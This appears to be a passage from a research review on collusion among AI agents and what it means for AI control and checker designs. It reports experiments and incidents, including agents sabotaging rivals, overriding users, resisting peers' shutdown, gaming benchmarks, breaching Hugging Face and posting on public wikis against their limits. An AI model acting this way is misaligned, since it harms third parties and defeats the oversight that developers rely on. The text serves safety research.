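A wider comparison found large differences in how often models cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models from seven companies play a set of games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's models cooperated at rates between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Switching between models from the same company could therefore change the expected cooperation rate far more with Google's models than with Anthropic's.

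Training can also change this behaviour. According to Anderson, Claude formed illegal cartels, lied, and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8.

In all of these experiments, the models gain by cooperating. High prices benefit every seller, and human sellers in the same position often collude too. The pricing results therefore give little reason to expect that a checker would protect the worker if it earns credit for finding flaws.

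### Copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the copies could not all succeed. It told three instances of one model to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. The instances worked on the same machine for up to four hours and didn't know about each other at the start. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model.

In all the models tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

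- Force: one instance locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the instances gave up.
- Truce: all three agreed to stop, or agreed on a way to settle the matter.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Their shared weights led the three instances to use similar methods against each other, but they pursued different outcomes because their prompts named different languages. This is strong evidence against assuming that copies of a model will cooperate by default when their goals come from their instructions.

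The evidence against a shared goal in the weights is weaker. The instances were following their instructions, and a model with a secret long-term aim might do that too. They also didn't recognise their rivals as copies at first, and a model that identifies with its copies can't act on that until it recognises them. Still, copies that shared a secret aim would have had good reason to avoid a fight that would draw attention to all three.

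The truces were not always good for oversight. In many of them, the instances removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the instances settled the conflict themselves by testing which language gave the fastest program. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions and let the winner take over. The instance working in Rust had looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. The copies were still bargaining over different goals, but they replaced their users' decisions with their own agreement, which a developer would want to know about in a system where one copy checks another. Some Mythos instances had also locked their rivals out before reversing the lockout and making peace, so damage could occur even in runs that ended in a truce.

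### Measuring collusion as a loss to the team

In a price war or a fight over one program, the agents have competing interests from the start. A hierarchy is supposed to work as a team, so collusion there means that some members serve themselves or each other at the team's expense. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, proposed a way to measure this. They set tasks in which the team's result has an exact score, such as sharing out software jobs, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. If *F* is the team's score, the loss from collusion is

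*F*(best cooperative outcome) − *F*(actual outcome).

A group counts as collusive if its choices cause a loss of at least a set amount. The best outcome can be hard to find, so an evaluator may instead measure the loss against what the team achieves under normal conditions.

The total doesn't show who benefited, so Nakamura and colleagues calculated how much each agent could have improved its own result by choosing differently while everyone else's choice stayed the same. The group's advantage is the average possible improvement for agents outside it minus the average for those inside it. In an invented example, two agents grab the easiest jobs and the team's score falls by 12 points, from 100 to 88. If each outsider could have done 5 points better and each member of the pair only 1 point better, the pair has an advantage of 4 points.

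Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents collude without being told to. They gave two randomly chosen agents in a team a private channel, which they described no differently from the public one. They ran 19 models on the same tasks with and without the private channel and compared the results for each model.

The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The average rise was 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with no effect.

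The conversations changed more clearly than the actions. Another AI model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The rating rose by a full point or more for only two models. Some of the increase may be ordinary teamwork. In one example, an agent claims a job that suits it and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of that from the effect of secrecy.

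One model, GPT-4.1-mini, gained a significant advantage when the researchers extended its test from 10 starting set-ups to 50, averaging 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat this finding as exploratory because they had chosen the model for its high first result. Larger models tended to collude less in their actions than smaller ones.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint score, its advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Many models can therefore favour a partner when told to, but they did not reliably do so without that instruction. Even with it, some pairs planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call collusion "on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would wrongly count these cases as successful collusion.

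As in the earlier experiments, success also depended on the agents' positions. In the hospital task, pairs told to sabotage the team did more damage when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies.

The tasks required one decision from each agent, so they can reveal cooperation for gain but not a plan that develops over time. Most teams also used a single model throughout. The results therefore can't show whether two copies collude more than two unrelated models would.

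### Protecting other agents from shutdown

Protecting another agent from shutdown, against instructions and with nothing to gain, would be better evidence of loyalty than joining a cartel. In 2026, Potter and colleagues reported that models sometimes do this, and *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeats their main tests on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In some tests, the model grades another agent's failing work, and a low grade means that agent will be shut down. In others, it manages files on a server that holds the other agent's weights and is about to be switched off. The researchers counted how often the model inflated the grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights somewhere safe, or behaved properly only when it thought someone was watching.

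The model also had a record of working with the other agent, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models favoured the other agent even when the record was bad, and generally more so when the record was good. In most tests the effect went in the same direction as in the original study, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points.

To check whether this was solidarity among AIs, the researchers replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across the four models tested, protection for the human and for the AI did not differ significantly. This result does not support the idea that models are especially loyal to other AIs, though the main tests had only 50 runs per condition and could have missed a moderate difference.

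The models also did little to hide why they misbehaved in their reasoning. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. A developer who could read this reasoning would probably catch the misbehaviour.

Results from one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, are less reassuring. Its total rate of misbehaviour barely changed between the first and last of three training stages, from 16.3% to 15.1%. But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Evaluators who tested only for copying would have concluded that training had largely fixed the problem.

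These findings suggest that a checker in a hierarchy might be lenient with a worker even if the two share no plan. A checker from another company might do the same, since models protected humans about as much as AIs. Withholding the record of past collaboration from the checker, and not telling it what happens to a worker that fails, might help more than changing its model. None of the replication's extensions compares an exact copy with an unrelated AI, so the replication can't rule out that models protect their own copies somewhat more.

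### Whether a compromise spreads

A partial compromise may spread if one compromised instance can persuade the others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of six coding agents. They gave one agent an idea and the urge to spread it, and gave the other five only their normal work. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the belief that AI should dominate humans. An agent counted as converted if its final memory file clearly promoted the idea.

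The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. When a team runs on copies of one model, its members are probably similarly susceptible, so one agent adopting the belief is evidence that the others could too.

Some of the Gemini teams came close to what the single-adversary assumption describes. Agents that had started out honest dropped their work, altered shared files to keep the idea alive, and discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues who hadn't adopted it. They now shared a goal that conflicted with their assignment, but that goal came from the researchers, who had used another model to rewrite the opening instructions repeatedly until they spread well. Truly harmful actions were rare, and the agents tried to send commands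 to an outside service in only one of 20 trials. The experiment shows that a shared goal can develop quickly from one compromised agent, but it doesn't show that copies already have one.

Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent and had to reach the rest through it. In most hierarchies, a worker has the same limitation because it reports only to the orchestrator, while a compromised orchestrator can contact every worker directly.

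Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed ideas along a chain of agents, each of which met the next briefly and then lost its context, keeping only its files. Agents kept passing something on, but many ideas changed, and later agents no longer shared the original aim. One idea began as support for American dominance and ended as concern for the type of computer system the agents ran on. The ideas that survived best included an instruction to copy the text exactly, and such text is easier for a filter to recognise.

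In further tests, the message gave agents a specific action to take, such as installing a program. The first agent converted the next one 61% of the time. Agents that stored the message in the file containing their standing instructions then passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that stored it elsewhere.

In the earlier example, the same-model checker stops being the better choice when the chance of collusion reaches 22%. If a compromised worker converted its checker 61% of the time, the chance would be far above that threshold. However, the messages had been tuned to work on particular models, and the agents were mostly idle. Agents busy with tasks passed the message on less often. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions reduced conversions almost to zero, and warned agents sometimes persuaded the converted agent to remove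 the message. With such a warning, this kind of spread would give little reason to reject the same-model checker, although a hostile goal in the shared weights could still be a reason to reject it.

A warning is less likely to help when neither the sender nor the receiver notices the influence. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents to love a particular three-digit number. Some numbers have hidden associations inside a model. For example, an agent told to love 613 becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The agents then talked in a chain, and the researchers excluded any conversation that mentioned the associated animal.

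The bias passed from one agent to the next but weakened. All six agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. The ten most suitable numbers for the lion made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name it as random numbers did. By the sixth agent, the average effect had fallen to about twice as likely. Of the ten animals tested, six still showed a statistically significant effect at the fourth agent and three at the sixth.

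The effect was very small on a measure closer to safety, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers associated with true answers with numbers associated with false ones. The gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Having the conversation at all lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% with a neutral prompt to about 74% for the third agent, whichever kind of number the first agent had.

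This is the one kind of spread to which copies should clearly be more vulnerable than unrelated models, because the link between a number and an animal is specific to a model. An agent running on another model could come to like 613 without developing any preference for lions. Weckbecker and colleagues didn't test mixed teams, but if they are right, placing a different model between two copies would not necessarily block the bias. That model could pass the number along without developing the preference, and the next copy could still develop it.

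## Incidents in which agents joined forces

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could talk to each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found each other, organised themselves and attacked another company. Nobody had designed this as a test of collusion, and no researcher's prompt gave the agents their plan. The incident therefore provides more direct evidence of what copies of a model do when they can work together than any of the experiments, although the conditions were unusual.

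### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 7, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, and intended each agent to work alone. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in.

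On July 8, one agent decided its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and much of what they shared was about ways to cheat.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags but held off using them, because they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so hundreds of agents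 spent days on a problem that didn't exist. They had all drawn the same mistaken conclusion from the same document, like the three simulated reviewers who shared one faulty source, so having more agents did not correct the mistake.

Some agents tried to learn more about the scorer from data stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 11, one of them found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident confirms that the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private data, including four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

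### How many agents took part

OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. "Tens of thousands" could plausibly mean anything from 20,000 to 90,000, which gives these shares:

| Agents | Share if OpenAI launched 20,000 | Share if OpenAI launched 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the message board (about 1,200) | 6% | 1.3% |
| Joined the attack (about 700) | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Participation looks much higher among agents that were already in contact. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were still active during it. Over 90% of them (at least 480) joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

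So a randomly chosen agent had at most a 6% chance of ending up on the board, but an agent that had already spent hours there was almost certain to join the attack. Quoting only one of these rates would make collusion between copies of a model seem either rare or nearly universal.

Most of the other agents probably never came across the board, so the first figure doesn't show that they refused. The investigators' transcripts cover only agents that had some contact with the board, so they can't show what the tens of thousands of others would have done if they had found it.

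The counts also differ in reliability. A simple text search for agents that had interacted with the board matched 1,196 transcripts, which is close to the figure of 1,200. The figure of 700 comes from an AI model that read the transcripts and judged whether each agent had joined the attack. It could be off by a fair amount, but not by enough to close the gap between a few percent and 90%.

### Why the agents on the board were unusual

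Agents with solvable tasks had little reason to look for help. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others.

A rough calculation shows how strong this selection could be. It assumes that OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks and that 93% of the agents on the board had unsolved tasks. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, and 25% of those reached the board, compared with only about 0.5% of agents with other tasks. If it launched 90,000, the shares fall to about 6% and 0.1%, so in either case most agents with an unsolved task never reached the board.

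OpenAI varied how much reasoning agents could do on a task, and those allowed more were also more likely to end up on the board. The 533 agents were therefore a selected group in at least three ways. Most had tasks that looked hopeless, many had kept trying for a long time, and all had already spent hours in a group devoted largely to cheating. The 90% figure is the chance that agents like these join one more forbidden project, and it is very weak evidence of how an ordinary instance would behave on a task it can do.

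The 90% chance of collusion applies only to a checker that is as stuck as the worker and has the same goal. In the earlier choice between two checkers, it would rule out the same-model checker only if that checker met both conditions.

### Mostly one model, but not only one

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The internal model is about the same size as Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and did not plan to release it.

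The group contradicts both parts of the usual rule that every instance of the untrusted model is hostile and every other model is not. It was much smaller than the total number of running copies of the internal model, and it included agents with different weights. An evaluator who trusted Sol and distrusted the internal model would have wrongly trusted a few dozen of the attackers.

Sol agents may have been less likely to join the attack than agents running the other model. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the text search, or about 10%, but for only about 5% of the agents that joined the attack. If both figures are right, roughly 30% of the Sol agents that came into contact with the board joined, compared with about 60% of the others. The 5% is an estimate, though, and OpenAI hasn't said how many agents of each model it launched.

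On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a third model, also internal, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's own systems. These agents had been trained differently from the first group and needed no direct contact with it.

### Coordinators, volunteers and quarrels

The agent that started the board had no special position, and no human appointed a leader. About ten hours later, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the founder handed over its notes. The newcomer then divided the cheating research into projects and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to it.

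Other coordinators took over once the attack on Hugging Face began. Agents specialised in parts of the work and developed rules for shared resources, under which an agent could own a resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules sometimes worked surprisingly well. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file vanished, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

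Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The records don't show whether this was because the group depended on its coordinators, since so many ordinary members stopped at the same time. The attack had also found nothing useful about the scorer.

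The strongest sign of loyalty to the group was that some agents risked their own tasks for it. Some experiments could crash an agent or make it fail, while the results would help only the others. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed, then tried to delay the experiment for two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the results could save hundreds. The volunteer's reasoning ends with a decision to honour its promise, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did.

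The volunteers often sacrificed little, because many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway for having seen a flag they weren't supposed to have. Agents with more to lose were more careful. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment set it up on itself, estimated the danger to its own score, and cancelled it minutes before finishing. An instance that cared only about a joint plan would have had no reason to protect its own score, and a single adversary would not have needed recruiters.

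The investigators saw no sign of free-riding. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly, and mostly shared what they found without asking for anything back. They pursued both their own tasks and the group's interests, which usually didn't conflict.

The agents also disrupted each other's work. One found that somebody had overwritten shared work after it had asked them to wait, and wondered whether this was reckless or malicious. Another gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and took their silence as consent. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Within hours, agents began signing messages cryptographically, the same remedy that Lamport and colleagues had proposed for the Byzantine generals problem. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and the group had sent 429 signed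 messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents in these incidents had to introduce themselves, ask questions, send files and prove who they were, which is evidence against the idea that copies know what the others know. But Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too cryptic to make sense without background, possibly because the sender and the reader were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This ability would also help a hostile worker that could slip only a few words to its checker.

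### Agents that objected

Threat models in which only some instances are compromised assume that the rest behave as intended. Many agents on the board recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One gave its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it".

One exception was an agent that decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. A second agent, which was probably taking part in the attack itself, vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed.

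No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, others saw no way to do it, and a few reported problems to the message board instead. For a developer, an instance that declines without telling anyone is much less useful than one that reports the problem. A risk estimate that counted every uncompromised instance as a working safeguard would have been badly wrong here.

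However, nobody had asked these agents to watch each other or offered them credit for reporting. The checker in the coding system does have that job. The incident shows that agents don't take on the job unless it is assigned, but it doesn't show how many would have done it if OpenAI had assigned it to them.

### Training agents to work together

OpenAI thinks one cause was training its leading models to launch subagents, delegate parts of a task to them and exchange information through an official tool. In old training runs, it found rare cases in which agents had left notes for each other in shared systems even though the tool was switched off. Some of these agents did better as a result, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the tool, where cooperating with other agents improves results.

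The internal model had also practised this kind of cooperation. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and OpenAI trained the model during that period. In one of the training runs that produced it, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents weren't meant to have, became much more common.

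This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't tested it by training a similar model without the collaboration tasks. Anthropic came closer to such a test when it left out the training it suspected of causing Claude's cartels. Training on tasks that couldn't be solved as intended also rewarded OpenAI's agents for searching their surroundings for unintended tools. That habit could have led them to the board even if they had never learned to work in teams. Wijk and colleagues heard about the collaboration training from an OpenAI researcher but did not investigate it.

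If OpenAI is right, developers of hierarchical systems face a trade-off. They need subagents that accept work from other agents and orchestrators that hand it out, but the agents on the board did both with strangers. A company is likely to train all its models with similar methods, so training for these behaviors could be a common cause of cooperation between different models. That might explain why Sol and the internal model cooperated so easily. A checker from the same company would not avoid this problem, even if it had different weights.

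### How far to trust the records

Most of what is known about the agents' motives comes from other AI agents. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the original agents' reasoning look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was.

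Sol had also taken part in the attack. Evaluators who use one instance of a model to investigate another face the same problem as a company whose checker runs on the same model as its worker. The investigators found no case of deliberate deception, but they say they can't rule it out.

The records also have gaps. The investigators had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but parts of many transcripts are missing, and the data cover only a little over 90% of that activity. Agents also communicated outside the board. At least 96 transcripts contain entries that agents falsified, though as far as the investigators could see, these were all small, obvious tests. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and removed some figures from the published report. These limitations cast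 little doubt on the size of the group or how quickly it turned on Hugging Face, but they make claims about why the agents did it less certain.

### Messages on a German wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported another message board used by OpenAI agents, in addition to the July one, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) summarises their report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, OpenAI had given these agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. They posted anyway, on a German programming wiki that anyone could edit.

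The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24, tbreak reports. In June they began to address each other and pool their answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The dates and tasks differ from those of the Hugging Face incident, so this was probably a separate group of agents. The group may also have been larger than the activity on one wiki suggests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that researchers later found traces on at least 12 more websites.

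The 3,700 names can't be counted as 3,700 agents, because the agents chose their own names and a single agent could use several. Douceur described the same problem in peer-to-peer networks. Investigators at OpenAI could trace nearly every message to a transcript, whereas Von Arx and colleagues had to work without internal access. The participation rate on the wiki is also unknown, because nobody has published how many agents could have reached it.

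The wiki group also seems to have been much more loosely organized. It averaged about five messages per name, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the July board. Three of 18,000 posts called the group a "swarm". Most of what has been made public looks like students passing notes in an exam, with each agent seeking answers to its own questions.

Still, the two cases together make it harder to blame the July incident on one peculiar benchmark. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 472* (2026) that more capable agents will increasingly find their own ways to communicate and form improvised collectives, and that these channels could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals. Both boards support the first part of that prediction, but neither group of agents is known to have developed a goal beyond doing well on its tasks.

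### Notes left for the next run

Agents from another company have cooperated across separate test runs. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, which it deliberately gave internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

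One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own account's login details for this purpose, then wrote instructions on how the agents should coordinate.

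AISI reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other 34 Mythos 5 runs contained no such action, although they used the same weights and had similar tasks. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI doesn't say how many later agents used what the first one had left, or how many saw it and ignored it, so there is no equivalent of the 90% figure from the Hugging Face incident.

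Impossible tasks were part of the cause here too. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the permitted scope. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and broke the rules anyway. AISI isn't sure when the agents realised they were dealing with real people.

The case exposes a gap in how evaluators usually define the adversary. The proof that full control is the worst case covers only instances of the untrusted model within a system, which leaves out instances from earlier runs. A worker that can read notes left by an earlier instance can collude with it, so a red team that controls only the current orchestrator, worker and checker can miss attacks that depend on those notes. Evaluators could fix this by letting the red team plant notes wherever earlier instances could have written them.

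### What each threat model would have predicted

The Hugging Face incident is the only one of the three with enough data to compare the threat models:

| Threat model | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full collusion | Nearly every copy of one model follows a single plan, and other models stay out | At most 6% of agents used the board, the plan took days to develop, and a second model joined |
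| Independent compromise | A few attackers, scattered among the agents | Over 90% of one group attacked the same target |
| Common cause | Agents in the same situation misbehave in the same way, even without contact | Agents with hopeless tasks tried to cheat, and some invented message boards separately |
| Spread | Participation follows contact and jumps after one agent's message | Hundreds of agents switched to Hugging Face after one posted a working method |

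The assumption that agents are compromised independently fits this incident worst. If each of 20,000 agents had joined the attack independently with a probability of 3.5%, about 19 of the 533 agents on the board would have joined, instead of more than 480. Those agents' special circumstances would raise the expected number, but they can't explain the timing. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% in one day, soon after one agent showed that the attack could be done.

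The evidence for a common cause comes mainly from what happened before the agents made contact. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the agents' messaging system, which erased everything on the old board. Within two days, new agents had created two more boards, about five hours apart, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. The new agents couldn't have got the idea from messages on the old board, so it must have come from the model's training and the situation they were in. In a test OpenAI ran after the incident, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when they were given the instructions and software of its public products. Because the weights stayed the same, this is an example of context-dependent misalignment.

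Training and hopeless tasks gave many agents a reason to cheat, but neither pointed them to Hugging Face. That idea spread from agent to agent without the specially tuned messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues had used in their laboratory teams, probably because the agents that received it were already looking for a way to cheat.

Assuming full collusion gives the wrong numbers for the whole population but nearly the right ones for agents in contact. This matters for hierarchies, whose members are always in contact. If something gives the orchestrator, the worker and the checker the same reason to break the rules, they can coordinate without first finding a message board. The earlier common-cause formula, which assumes that a shared cause affects either every agent or none, is a fair approximation for such a small team but a poor one for 20,000 isolated agents.

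An invented example shows how much the shared situation can change an estimate. Suppose that one task in a thousand puts the coding system in a hopeless position, and that the worker and the checker each then have a 90% chance of cheating. Each would cheat in 0.09% of tasks. A developer who treated them as independent would expect both to cheat in fewer than one task in a million. Both would actually cheat in 0.081% of tasks, a thousand times as often, because they are likely to cheat on the same tasks.

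All of these agents were trying to do well on a test. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and nothing in the transcripts suggests they had a goal that would have continued after the benchmark. The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies cooperate when they gain from it, but weak evidence that they share a hidden plan. In the coding system, giving the checker credit for finding flaws would stop helping if the company judged the checker and the worker by the same impossible standard, such as requiring the password-reset page to pass an automated test that no correct code could pass.

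## What developers' risk reports assume about collusion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated readily but showed no sign of a goal that would have lasted beyond the test. When developers judge their own models, they have to consider both that copies may work together because it helps with a task and that they may share a hidden plan. Anthropic has considered both possibilities in a series of risk reports since 2025, though other developers may make different assumptions.

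### The pilot and the first section on collusion

Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, finished that October. Anthropic takes a position on collusion in its discussion of the model's goals, rather than in a separate section. It thought Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. In the rare cases where the model clearly misbehaved, its goals mostly came from the situation it was in. Anthropic therefore did not expect sabotage that had to be "coordinated across many unconnected contexts".

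Anthropic in effect rejects the single-adversary assumption as a description of Opus 4, but not as a way of testing safeguards. Its position doesn't rule out a single bad instance. Anthropic found its evidence strongly reassuring about harm that takes a long, reliable and well-hidden effort, but less so about harm from one-off actions, such as a worker adding one security flaw.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on collusion between the model and the models that check it. Anthropic uses Claude models to grade a new model's work in training, monitor its behaviour and score its safety tests. If those models concealed misbehaviour by Opus 4.6, much of the other evidence in the report would be worthless. Anthropic judged such collusion unlikely.

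A shorter passage applies to hierarchies. Opus 4.6 is poor at complicated reasoning unless it writes the reasoning down, where people and monitors can read it. Anthropic concluded that the model probably couldn't devise a very complex plan in secret or pass one to other instances in coded messages, and that the same was probably true of subagents in the same session. This argument is reasonable against elaborate conspiracies but much weaker against simple ones, because a checker that shares the worker's goal doesn't need a complicated message to approve one bad piece of code. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had no direct evidence for its view that Opus 4.6 doesn't generally hide coded content in its output.

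### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the company defines two forms of misalignment:

- Coherent misalignment: the model amounts to a single, fairly consistent misaligned agent, and misaligned computation influences most of what it does. Such an agent may be careful enough to look harmless much of the time.
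- Context-dependent misalignment: the model amounts to several agents, which different inputs bring out, and at least one of them is misaligned. In other contexts the model really is safe and has nothing to hide.

Anthropic treats these as the ends of a spectrum. It suggests that if researchers could see inside the model well enough to recognise misaligned computation, they could roughly measure coherence by the share of all possible inputs that would trigger such computation.

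Coherent misalignment resembles the single-adversary assumption, because nearly every instance would be hostile and have similar goals. But the instances might be unable to identify each other or coordinate when to act. Context-dependent misalignment resembles partial compromise, since a trigger that appears only in the worker's input would affect only the worker.

The second match is loose because Anthropic's measure counts the inputs that set off misalignment, while a threat model counts the instances that are compromised. Suppose 1% of inputs set off misalignment. If the three instances in the coding system read unrelated material, each has a separate 1% chance of being compromised, and the risk of harm is the 0.22% calculated earlier. If all three read the same material, they turn hostile together or not at all, so the risk is 1%. The misalignment is equally coherent in both cases, so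 a developer can't tell from coherence alone which risk applies.

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that coherent misalignment is more dangerous:

1. The model is more likely to be misaligned when its best opportunity for harm comes along. This matters most for harms such as undermining important research, where a few rare opportunities could account for most of the damage.
2. The model can take many small harmful actions that add up, and can prepare something in one context for use in another.
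3. Training is more likely to have brought the misalignment out and penalised its visible signs, so any that survives is more likely to be well hidden.
4. Agents that are only rarely misaligned can help supervise other agents, provided that their failures are independent.

Anthropic also expects coherent misalignment to be easier to detect, because testers are more likely to come across an input that triggers it. Signs of it might appear in the model's written reasoning, in a staged opportunity to misbehave (a honeypot), or during real work inside the company. Even a very large number of tests could miss misalignment that has a narrow trigger. Anthropic therefore uses its alignment tests mainly to rule out coherent misalignment, and relies more on trial use and monitoring to catch the context-dependent kind.

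The third reason conflicts with this expectation. If training removes the obvious cases of coherent misalignment, the remaining cases are the hardest for testers to see. Coherent misalignment is then easier to detect only while models are bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview was bad at this, but in a more capable model, coherent misalignment could become the harder kind to detect.

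An experiment in the same report shows that a narrow trigger can hide bad behaviour from an alignment audit. Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after several contexts had used the same external memory file. The audit missed the problem, although audits had caught the misaligned models in all three earlier exercises of this kind. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the bad behaviour. Anthropic said that nothing in its current use of models would trigger such behaviour, but that a new tool could change this. If the agents in a hierarchy shared a memory file, the same trigger could reach all of them.

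### Copies as supervisors

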